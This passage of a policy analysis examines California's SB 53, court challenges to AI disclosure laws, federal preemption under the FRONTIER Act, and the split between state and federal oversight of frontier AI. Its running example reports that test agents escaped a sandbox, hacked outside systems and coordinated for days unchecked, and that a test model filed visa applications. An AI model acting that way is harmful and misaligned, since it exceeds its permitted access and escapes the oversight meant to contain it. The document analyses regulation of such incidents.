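xAI appealed, and a Ninth Circuit panel heard the case on November 18. The judges appeared skeptical of xAI's position and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. Judges' questions do not always predict their ruling. The court had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

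SB 53 would not stand or fall as a whole under these cases, because its duties involve different kinds of speech.

A model's release date, its intended uses and a short account of a critical safety incident are mostly factual. If AB 2013 survives, the requirements to disclose this information probably will too. Incident reports are also confidential, so they don't force a company to take a public position.

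Frameworks and risk assessments are more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because a developer has to say how likely it thinks its model is to contribute to a catastrophe and which safeguards it considers acceptable. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not make online businesses report on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material, because the reports required opinions on a controversial subject. A developer could make the same argument about catastrophic AI risk, which experts and politicians dispute.

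California can respond that a model's ability to help someone make a nerve agent is a property of the product that an expert can test, whereas deciding which posts count as extremism requires a judgment about other people's speech. SB 53 also lets each developer choose its own methods and thresholds, so no developer has to endorse the state's view of the danger. California probably has the better argument, but *X Corp.* gives developers grounds for a serious challenge.

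Losing on this point would seriously weaken California's enforcement, because the duty to follow a framework depends on having one. If a court struck down the duty to publish, a developer could withdraw its framework, and the attorney general would have no framework to enforce.

**False statements.** California can ban companies from making false claims about a product's safeguards to attract customers. SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk is broader because it also covers statements that don't help sell a product. If an executive wrote in a newspaper that fears about the company's models are exaggerated, prosecuting that statement would look much more like policing a political debate. The good-faith exception makes such a case unlikely, and a court could limit the ban to factual claims about the company's own models and safeguards.

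SB 53 is less exposed than AB 2013 to a trade-secret claim, because it lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish.

### Why general law is harder to attack

OpenAI cannot easily use these compelled-speech cases against Bonta's lawsuit, because the nuisance claim concerns how the company ran its tests and the deception claim concerns statements it chose to make. The main free-speech question is whether those statements were commercial speech, which was also the issue in *Kasky v. Nike*. The state would have to meet a higher standard for any that were not.

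In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed a state to enforce a general law against the press. Two newspapers had promised a source confidentiality and then printed his name. They argued that making them pay damages would violate the freedom of the press. The Court disagreed because the state law on keeping promises applied to everyone and affected the press only incidentally. California can similarly hold OpenAI to rules that apply to a bank or a carmaker, even though OpenAI publishes research and produces text.

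General law is also hard to block in advance. xAI could ask a federal court to suspend AB 2013 because that statute is about AI developers, but no company could plausibly ask a court to suspend the whole UCL. Nor could a company easily turn to federal court once the state has sued. In *Huffman v. Pursue* (1975), Ohio officials had used a public nuisance law against a movie theater, and the Supreme Court held that a federal judge should normally not interfere with such a case. OpenAI would therefore probably have to raise its constitutional defenses in San Francisco Superior Court and appeal if it lost. The Justice Department would have more freedom because the Ninth Circuit has not applied this rule to suits by the United States, but it would still need a legal ground for its suit.

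Congress could remove much of this protection. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court stopped state attorneys general from using their general consumer protection laws against misleading airfare advertisements, because Congress had preempted state enforcement "relating to" airlines' rates, routes or services. A federal statute with similar wording about AI development could defeat Bonta's suit, even though the UCL never mentions AI. The outcome would depend on that statute's savings clause, which lists the state laws that remain in force.

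### Where the advantage ends

A court can issue a very specific order under a general law. The longer and more technical an injunction against OpenAI becomes, the more it resembles a statute written for AI developers, and a judge will have to examine what the injunction requires.

| Possible order | Effect outside California | Constitutional risk |
|---|---|---|
| A person must respond to serious alerts during hacking tests that OpenAI runs from San Francisco | Indirect | Low |
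| OpenAI must stop making specified false claims about its tests | Customers elsewhere see corrected claims | Low |
| OpenAI must use the same safeguards in tests run entirely from other states | Direct | Moderate |
| OpenAI must train every future model to refuse a list of requests | Changes what users in every state receive | High |

The first two orders regulate what a California company does and says from its headquarters. The third is harder to justify because the UCL may not cover a test with no real connection to the state. A court can order a defendant to act outside California, but only if the underlying California law covers the conduct.

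The Supreme Court has also limited a state's power to punish a company in order to change what it lawfully does elsewhere. In *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996), an Alabama jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages because BMW sold repainted cars as new, a practice that was legal in some other states. The Court held that Alabama could protect its own consumers but could not use the award to impose its policy on the whole country. OpenAI could cite the case to challenge penalties calculated from customers nationwide. The case would help less against an order to contain agents, since no state is known to permit breaking into other people's computers.

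An order about training would raise the hardest questions. xAI argued in Colorado that compliance would mean "redesigning, retraining, or constraining" its model, and that this would change the model's expression. Courts have not settled whether a model's output counts as protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that early stage. The order's purpose would also matter. Training a model not to break out of a sandbox mainly affects what it does to computers, while training it not to discuss hacking would also affect what it tells a student or a security researcher in another state.

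Orders from several states could conflict. Myrow reports that 15 other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack. If California ordered OpenAI to keep complete logs of its agents' reasoning and another state ordered it to delete personal data from the same logs, the company would have concrete evidence of a burden on interstate commerce.

The state can avoid most of these problems by requiring results instead of particular designs. An order could require OpenAI to keep its agents out of other organizations' systems during high-risk tests, and to prove to an independent expert that its safeguards work. The company could then choose to retrain its models, isolate its machines or cancel a test.

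## What would the bills in Congress leave to California?

Congress can displace SB 53 by statute, which the president could not do by executive order. It had not done so by early December 2026, and its proposals had narrowed over the previous 18 months. The first proposal would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law on AI, while the latest would set a federal minimum and let states go further. The most detailed bill, introduced in July 2026, would probably end SB 53's incident reporting but leave most of the state's case against OpenAI intact.

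### From the moratorium to the June draft

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that barred states for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models or systems, and set no federal safety rules to replace those laws. The Senate voted 99–1 on July 1 to remove the ban, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. Newsom had not yet signed SB 53, but California could not have enforced it until mid-2035 if the House version had become law with the rest of the budget that month.

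On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework, which is a list of requests to Congress and not a bill. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". States would keep their generally applicable laws, including those that protect children and consumers. Preemption on these terms would put SB 53 at risk but probably not the UCL. The White House also opposed creating a federal body to write rules for AI broadly.

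Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use or deploy models. A document from Trahan's office said the draft would preempt AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data, and would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general would have enforced the federal standards instead. Roll Call notes that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

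The phrase "regulating the development" was broad enough that it could have covered a state rule on how securely a developer tests its agents, as well as SB 53's disclosure duties. On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze, warning that the industry would use it in court to get state measures struck down, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption made it harmful on balance.

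The sponsors then spent seven weeks revising the draft. Bullock called the revised bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to a release from Trahan's office reproduced by Capitol Releases.

### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the revised bill, H.R. 9925, on July 23 with two more sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses SB 53's threshold of 10^26 computing operations and divides developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

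| Developer | Finances over the previous 36 months, with affiliates | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a transparency report at release; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance; report on risks from internal use; register with the government |
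| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a federally licensed organization to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

Counting spending as well as revenue changes which companies have the heavier duties. A company that earned $600 million last year but spent only $800 million on AI over three years would have to publish a framework under SB 53 but not under the federal bill. A young company with little revenue and a very large training budget could have to publish one under the federal bill but not under SB 53.

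A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks. SB 53 sets none. The outside organizations would judge a very large developer's safeguards by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and would report at least every six months. The developer would have to respond to their recommendations, but the bill lists no penalty for rejecting one.

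The bill also requires developers to report more incidents than SB 53 does. They would have to report any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, and any loss of control of the model even if nobody was hurt. They would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has occurred. The Hugging Face attack would almost certainly qualify, although the bill does not define loss of control. OpenAI would have had to report it by July 23, three days after linking the attack to its agents, or earlier if it already had enough facts to suspect them.

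The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Violating an order could cost $10 million per day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

### What California's attorney general would gain

State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and summaries of internal risk. Those who did could sue under the federal law for an injunction and for up to $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. These powers are stronger than Bonta's under SB 53, which authorizes no injunctions and no penalties against smaller developers.

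But the US attorney general could block a state's case by suing over the same violation. A state could not sue a developer while the federal suit was pending, and if the state had sued first, a court would have to pause its case. The pause would end if the federal case was dismissed without a binding decision on the merits. A lenient federal settlement might therefore leave California with nothing to pursue.

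The opt-in depends partly on federal officials. The bill lets attorneys general opt in "pursuant to" regulations on the procedure, but it permits rather than requires the Under Secretary to write those regulations. If the Under Secretary issued none, a developer could argue that no state had validly opted in.

### What section 9 would bar

Section 9(b) says that no state may adopt or enforce a law, regulation, order or other requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

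- **Risk transparency:** what developers must disclose about catastrophic risk, including their policies, test results and related facts about their models
- **Outside checks:** audits, certification and other third-party assessments concerning catastrophic risk
- **Incident reporting:** reports to government about safety or security incidents involving an AI model.

The bar would block several of the changes California's Government Operations Agency recommended in November, such as mandatory testing by licensed verification organizations. It is less likely to block the state's existing auditor laws, because SB 813 is voluntary and AB 1405 regulates auditors, not developers.

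SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive too. The first and third areas concern disclosures and reports by a developer, and a rule against firing an engineer who talks to the attorney general doesn't require the developer to disclose or report anything. The protections matter because the federal bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

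The third area, incident reporting, may be wider than the sponsors intended. The first two are tied to catastrophic risk, which the bill defines by reference to frontier models, but the third refers to "an AI model" without a size limit. Read literally, section 9 would stop California from requiring incident reports from a small developer that has no federal duty to file them. But a court might read the area more narrowly because the heading contains the words "Frontier AI".

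Timing could create another gap. Section 9 has no start date of its own, so it would normally apply as soon as the bill became law. The federal government would have up to 180 days to set up its reporting system, and large developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. If section 9 displaced SB 53's equivalent duties immediately, neither California nor the federal government could enforce such duties in the meantime.

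Unlike the June draft, the introduced bill puts no time limit on preemption. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a December 1 panel, a Utah legislator criticized a three-year provision in the "Frontier AI Act", but that provision was in the June draft.

### What section 9 would save

The bill has four savings clauses, under which states could still:

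- adopt and enforce generally applicable laws that "do not target artificial intelligence developers"
- regulate the businesses and people who deploy or use AI, including through consumer protection, criminal and privacy law
- protect minors from harm caused by AI systems
- set rules for state agencies' own purchase and use of AI.

The state may not use the second clause to impose substantive obligations on developers concerning the development, training, evaluation or release of models. California could use it to regulate a hospital that relies on a chatbot, but not how OpenAI tests its agents. To regulate that testing, the state would need the first clause or a rule outside the three barred areas.

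### Trahan's floor

On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that replaces the bar with floor preemption, which overrides weaker state laws and leaves more protective ones in force. Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that she had not released the full text.

The revision would also widen incident reporting and add audits and disclosures for AI systems that help build new models, according to a Politico report summarized in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him.

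A floor would give California much more freedom, but how much depends on who decides whether a state law is "more protective". Published accounts of the outline do not cover this. In existing federal law, health-privacy regulations define a "more stringent" state law in some detail, with criteria such as whether it gives patients greater access to their records. The main financial-privacy law instead assigns the decision to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

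If the bill let the Under Secretary decide whether California's AI laws are preempted, that decision would be made by an official of an administration that has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. If the bill didn't specify who decides, judges would do so after a developer sued or raised preemption as a defense. California should prefer judges, although courts might disagree with one another for several years.

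Congress would also have to specify whether courts should compare SB 53 as a whole with the federal law or compare each duty separately, because the results could differ. Some comparisons have no obvious answer, such as whether a duty to publish incident details quickly protects the public more than it helps attackers.

### Three California powers compared

The table compares two of California's existing powers with a hypothetical 2027 state law that would require developers to have a person watch high-risk tests and stop a test if agents leave the sandbox. The floor column assumes that Trahan's bill keeps the July bill's federal duties and savings clauses.

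| California power | July bill | Floor | Wording that decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's incident reporting | Probably displaced | Probably displaced unless California strengthens it | "New"; "more protective" |
| A 2027 monitoring duty | Probably survives | Should survive | The three barred areas; "more protective" |
| The attorney general's UCL and nuisance claims | Survive, but parts of an injunction are at risk | Survive, with less risk to an injunction | "Generally applicable"; "target" |

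**Incident reporting.** The July bill does not define "new". California could argue that SB 53's duties are not new because they have applied since January 2026. A developer could answer that "new" means additional to the federal duties, which would include a separate report to Cal OES. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) supports the developer's reading, since it says the clause "is aimed at" laws such as SB 53. A sponsor's summary does not bind a court, but it makes California's reading hard to defend.

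A federal floor might not preserve California's existing reporting duty either, because SB 53 is weaker than the July bill on two points. It gives developers 15 days to report instead of the bill's 72 hours, and it generally requires a death or injury before a loss of control is reportable. The Government Operations Agency's proposed 48-hour deadline would be stricter than the July bill's. If California combined it with a definition of an incident as wide as the bill's, the state law should survive, though Trahan could still shorten the federal deadline in her revision.

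The state might lose less information than this suggests. If SB 53's reporting duty survived, Cal OES could let developers meet it by following the federal system, as SB 53 already allows. Under the July bill, the attorney general could get the federal reports by opting in, but Cal OES would have no right of its own to receive them.

**The monitoring duty.** Section 9(b) does not appear to bar the 2027 law, because watching a test is not disclosure, an outside audit or a report to government. The June draft would probably have preempted it as a law regulating development. California would still need to draft carefully, because requiring developers to send Cal OES a log of every escape would fall within incident reporting. A developer could also argue that the duty obstructed the federal system, but the bill creates no monitoring rule that the duty would clearly contradict.

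If federal law set only a minimum standard, California could probably also require the logs, but it would have to show that they added protection beyond what federal law already required.

The UCL and nuisance law apply to businesses of every kind, so the first savings clause should protect Bonta's suit. He could still seek penalties for misleading safety claims, for instance. But any part of a UCL claim that relied on a displaced provision of SB 53 would probably fail, because the developer would no longer have broken a valid state law.

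The remedy is more open to challenge, because section 9(b) covers an "order" as well as a law, and an injunction against OpenAI plainly applies to an AI developer. If a judge made the company submit its sandbox to an independent expert, OpenAI could argue that the order imposed a new obligation in the area of outside checks. California could reply that a court order enforcing a general law is part of that law's enforcement, which the savings clause protects. California's reading is better, since almost any injunction names the company it binds. An order that only required OpenAI to monitor its tests would avoid the dispute. If the federal law set only a minimum standard, California could also defend the expert's inspection as additional protection.

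### What the November election changed

Democrats won control of both chambers. According to Lau and colleagues, they hold at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and lead 56–44 in the Senate. When the new Congress begins in January, any bill that the current one has not passed will expire. Trahan's party will then control the House committees that decide which bills advance, so she needs Obernolte's support less than she did in July.

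Trahan's bill has competitors. In June, Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) predicted that a Democratic House would probably start from the party's own AI framework rather than her bipartisan deal. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI said her June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Her move to a federal floor may answer part of that criticism. Two other Democrats and a Republican released a separate outline in November.

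For a floor to become law, someone must write the full text and introduce it in the new Congress. House committees would normally consider it before the full House votes. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic caucus. Both chambers must pass the same text.

President Trump could still veto it. His December 2025 order asked for a national standard that would forbid conflicting state laws, and a floor would leave many of those laws in force. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, that would be 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, which is 31 and 11 more than the Democrats have. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in rules for frontier models, but says divided government makes the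 scope and timing of any law uncertain.

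## Should states or federal bodies police frontier model safety?

Federal agencies know more than states about what frontier models can do, but most of the laws that specifically bind frontier developers are state laws. Congress may change that in 2027.

### What each level can do now

The table shows what the main efforts by the federal government and by states other than California can force a developer to do as of early December 2026.

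| Effort | What it can compel |
|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation | Documents and sworn testimony |
| Commerce Department's AI testing center | Nothing |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Nothing |
| Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI | Evidence through discovery; a change in conduct only if a judge orders it |
| Fifteen states' demand that OpenAI preserve records | Nothing directly, though destroying the records could lead to court sanctions |
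| Illinois's frontier AI law | A yearly outside audit, once the duty applies |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety plans and incident reports, from January 1, 2027 |

The FTC confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to Keith (2026) in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena that a federal court can enforce. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The commission also plans to question senior executives under oath. The FTC takes testimony only for its own investigations, although CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to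 Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* suggests that the commission could make the companies testify before Congress.

The FTC can sue over unfair or deceptive practices anywhere in the country, but it generally cannot get civil penalties for a company's first violation of Section 5. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the US Supreme Court also took away the FTC's main way of recovering consumers' money. A first FTC case against OpenAI might therefore end with an order and no fine, whereas California can seek penalties immediately. Breaking an FTC order can cost a company more than $50,000 per violation, and these orders usually last 20 years.

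The Commerce Department's testing center was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the administration began replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official names. In May 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. Developers often give it models with reduced safeguards, and it can test them in classified settings.

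All of this is voluntary, and no statute permanently establishes the center, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes. By November the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

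A June executive order asks developers for up to 30 days' access to certain models before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*. The White House said on August 3 that it had finalized this voluntary arrangement, but it did not disclose the document or the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Even a mandatory version of this review might have missed the danger in July, because the review happens shortly before release and OpenAI's main model was still in internal research.

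On September 29, executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed an accord with President Trump on outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* says the accord seems to have no legal force. Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of federal officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The group has 120 days to recommend how to oversee AI, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*.

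The force has sent mixed signals about incident reporting. In the fall, Anthropic disclosed that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website. The force responded that reporting such incidents was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the force's statement named no sanctions or way to monitor compliance. Clayton then said the force was considering mandatory reporting, which implies that companies were not yet legally required to report.

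The federal government has required more of developers in the past. In January 2024, the Commerce Department began using the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make some developers report safety test results before release, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). President Biden had ordered this in 2023, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The Act still exists, so a president could try again, but developers might challenge the use of a defense production law to supervise their testing.

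Florida is seeking a court order against OpenAI, but its case concerns ChatGPT as sold to the public, so a win might not change how the company runs internal tests. Fifteen states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack. Their demand mainly makes it harder for the company to claim later that it did not expect litigation, and is not itself a lawsuit.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to ML Strategies. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The New York law sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an AI office inside the state's financial regulator, which brings New York closer than California to having a specialist agency.

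### The case for federal control

In its March framework, the Trump administration argues that states should not regulate AI development at all, because it is inherently interstate and affects foreign policy and national security (National Law Review, *The Politics of AI Regulation*, 2026). The July attack supports the claim that AI development crosses borders. A San Francisco company's test reached the servers of a New York company, and California alleges that OpenAI's models also got into Australian government websites. California cannot negotiate with Australia, and no state can supervise a developer that has no connection to it.

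California still has an interest in a dangerous test conducted in the state, even if the damage occurs elsewhere. If a factory in Ohio polluted a river that flowed into Kentucky, Ohio could still punish the factory. The fact that harm can cross state borders is a good reason to add a federal regulator, but a weaker reason to remove a state one.

The federal government also has knowledge that states lack. Its testers can compare a model's abilities with classified information about foreign hackers or weapons programs, which few state officials have the security clearances to see. That information matters for judging whether a model could help someone build a nerve agent, but it matters less for the July attack, where the alleged failures were an insecure sandbox and unheeded warnings. California can hire an outside security expert to assess those failures, and the expert wouldn't need a clearance.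 Federal knowledge also does little for the public if the center that has it cannot order a developer to fix anything.

The third argument is about cost. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, told the December 1 panel that state rules can contradict one another. Keith reported that Schruers cited online safety laws that require age verification while restricting the personal data a company may keep to do it. Schruers said inconsistent rules are hardest on small businesses and could lead some services to leave a state. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a letter from several groups to Congress, makes a similar argument for temporarily preempting some state AI laws while Congress develops a durable national framework.

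The best-known figure for this cost is $600 billion. It comes from CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), in which the group's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates what the federal government would gain by 2035 if Congress overrode state AI laws. The figure has two parts:

- **Cheaper contracts, $39 billion.** A CCIA survey found that AI tools make workers 15% more productive. Wagener assumes that national rules would increase adoption among federal contractors by 20%, which gives a 3% gain on $1.3 trillion of professional services.
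- **Extra tax revenue, $561 billion.** He takes a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model that AI will raise US output by 1.5% by 2035, and applies the usual federal share of 17.3% to the added output in each year.

The second calculation is seriously flawed because Wagener credits preemption with the whole gain that Penn Wharton forecast from AI. That would be right only if AI added nothing to the economy while state laws remained in force, but he says just that adoption would "likely slow significantly". If state laws held back a tenth of the gain, preemption would bring in about $56 billion in tax revenue, though the analysis gives no evidence for a tenth over any other share. Broadband Breakfast also notes that the total rests on CCIA's own assumptions, not an independent estimate.

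The figure is also very sensitive to those assumptions. Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), Wagener had put the benefit at up to $269 billion. The later total is more than twice as high, even though it includes only $39 billion in savings on contracts, down from $65 billion.

The estimate also covers AI laws in general. Wagener counts 1,134 state bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, using data last updated that July, before Newsom signed SB 53. *The Patchwork Myth*, published in the conservative magazine Commonplace, cites a survey in which only 33 of 276 state AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 regulated how private businesses develop or use AI. Many of the others funded research or set up task forces. Conflicts between states are still possible, but the cost argument is much stronger for a start-up selling hiring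 software in 50 states than for OpenAI, because the handful of companies covered by SB 53 can afford to write a safety framework.

### The case for the states

Congress has not passed a law on frontier safety. Maryland Governor Wes Moore, a Democrat, said in October that governors "cannot just sit on our hands" while Washington fails to act, according to CBS News' *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off at the Knees*, an opinion article, argues that the alternative to a patchwork of state laws is almost no lasting federal law, rather than one coherent federal law.

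Representative Obernolte said on November 22 that Congress could still pass a bipartisan bill this year, according to Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026). But two of the three December panelists, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia and Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC, did not expect a comprehensive law within a year. Their forecast seems more likely to be right, since the current Congress has only weeks left and one sponsor of its main bill is rewriting it.

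Congress has also arguably made a choice by not regulating AI. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* quotes Trump as saying the government can look for bad conduct with "our already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System". But much of that system is state law, including the law behind both claims in California's suit. The White House's March framework would also let states enforce general laws against AI developers. By the administration's own reasoning, Bonta's suit is a legitimate response to the attack, although federal officials might see an injunction that rewrote OpenAI's testing procedures as regulating development.

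Supporters of state action also say that states can try different approaches and show Congress which ones work. Fiefia told the panel that he plans to bring back a Utah bill under which AI companies would have to make their safety protocols public, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. With Illinois requiring audits and New York requiring faster reports, lawmakers will have several approaches to compare.

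By comparing their laws, states can learn which procedures produce useful information, such as whether 72 hours is long enough to write an accurate report. They will learn much less about which laws prevent disasters, because serious incidents are rare and each company's practices are largely the same everywhere. If an Illinois audit leads OpenAI to fix its sandbox, for example, the sandbox becomes safer for everyone, so comparing incidents in Illinois and Utah would not measure the law's effect.

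The most practical argument for state enforcement is that state attorneys general can sue now. California filed its case four months after the attack. The FTC can sue too, but if federal officials decide not to, a state still can. That is valuable when the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also belongs to the White House's task force. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes the task force as seemingly more interested in the industry's leadership than in regulation. Still, Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone, so he may not be lenient with them.

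State officials have political interests as well. An attorney general who wants higher office may pursue a famous defendant over a more dangerous one, and California's budget depends on the companies it supervises. Problems are less likely to be ignored if both state and federal agencies enforce safety rules, but companies then have to answer similar questions twice. The FTC can share confidential material with state investigators if they promise to protect it, which would reduce some of this duplication.

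### Who wants what

Most participants want some federal role. They disagree mainly about whether a federal law should replace state laws or add to them.

The administration's position is unclear. It asks for one national standard, but according to El Cronista, Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation. Without federal regulation, a national standard would mostly limit what states can do. Clayton has departed somewhat from this position by considering mandatory reports and by saying of companies whose products hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

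CCIA's public position is softer than its $600 billion estimate suggests. Schruers said that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the industry wants consistency. Butler also accepts the value of consistency, but EPIC wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. Courts would then resolve direct conflicts between state and federal law under ordinary preemption rules. A company could accept this if the federal law were strong enough that states had little reason to add to it.

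On November 22, the National Governors Association proposed principles under which the federal government would handle national and international risks in AI development, while states would remain free to protect residents and govern how people and organizations use AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *'Humans must stay in control'*). The plan also calls for independent safety reviews of advanced models and mandatory reports of serious incidents. The association says the principles should inform the incoming Congress (*Governors Call for AI Action*, 2026).

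In a September letter to Congress, quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI*, Bonta and other attorneys general asked for "comprehensive federal regulation and safety protocols", federal oversight of safety testing, and international cooperation on the pace of AI. They said they were trying to hold developers accountable under state law but that federal oversight was "urgently needed to prevent future disasters". Bonta's lawsuit is consistent with that request. He wants federal rules, with state enforcement until they exist and probably afterward.

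OpenAI favors what it calls "reverse federalism", in which large states adopt similar rules first and Congress then builds a national standard on them. This helps explain why the company supported California's auditor laws and proposed changes to SB 53 while also publishing a blueprint for a federal framework. In that blueprint, OpenAI says that effective governance requires being able to see how frontier capabilities are evolving.

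The approach has the advantage of giving states working rules before Congress acts. It also suits OpenAI, because a company that helps write the laws of a few large states could shape a national standard with much less effort than it would take to persuade Congress. If a federal law then preempted stricter state rules, the company's early success would become permanent. So far the states have not followed one model, since Illinois requires audits that California does not.

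### Disagreements within the parties

Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders in 2025 to oppose the ten-year moratorium, warning that it threatened "to undo all the work states have done", according to the Republican Governors Association. Later that year, three House Republicans, Marjorie Taylor Greene, Thomas Massie and Chip Roy, opposed adding preemption to a defense bill because they considered it federal overreach, Reason (2025) reported. A professor quoted in Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) said that a federal law following the White House's framework could override parts of Republican-led Texas's own AI law.

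Some opponents of one form of preemption would still limit state control of frontier models. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was instrumental in defeating the moratorium, but her draft bill would preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, according to National Law Review. Fiefia, also a Republican, opposes broad preemption but would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

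Attorneys general also agree more widely about protecting children from AI than about frontier safety. In 2025, California Attorney General Bonta announced that he and 44 other attorneys general, including those of Florida, Idaho and Louisiana, had warned AI companies about harm to children. Far fewer signed the September 2026 letter on frontier safety, and most of them were Democrats, although Oklahoma's Republican attorney general joined. Voters may be less divided than officials. An AP-NORC poll cited by CBS News found that eight in ten adults consider it extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control.

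### Dividing the work, tested on the Hugging Face attack

Many proposals make the federal government responsible for catastrophic risk and the states responsible for consumer harm. This division works well for clear cases. A model that helps terrorists make a virus is a national danger, and a chatbot that tricks a pensioner into buying a worthless insurance policy is an ordinary consumer protection case.

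The Hugging Face attack raises both federal and state concerns. Agents found an unknown vulnerability and coordinated for days without anyone stopping them, which is an early warning of a national danger. A company also allegedly gave customers false assurances about how it tested those agents, and state attorneys general typically handle such claims.

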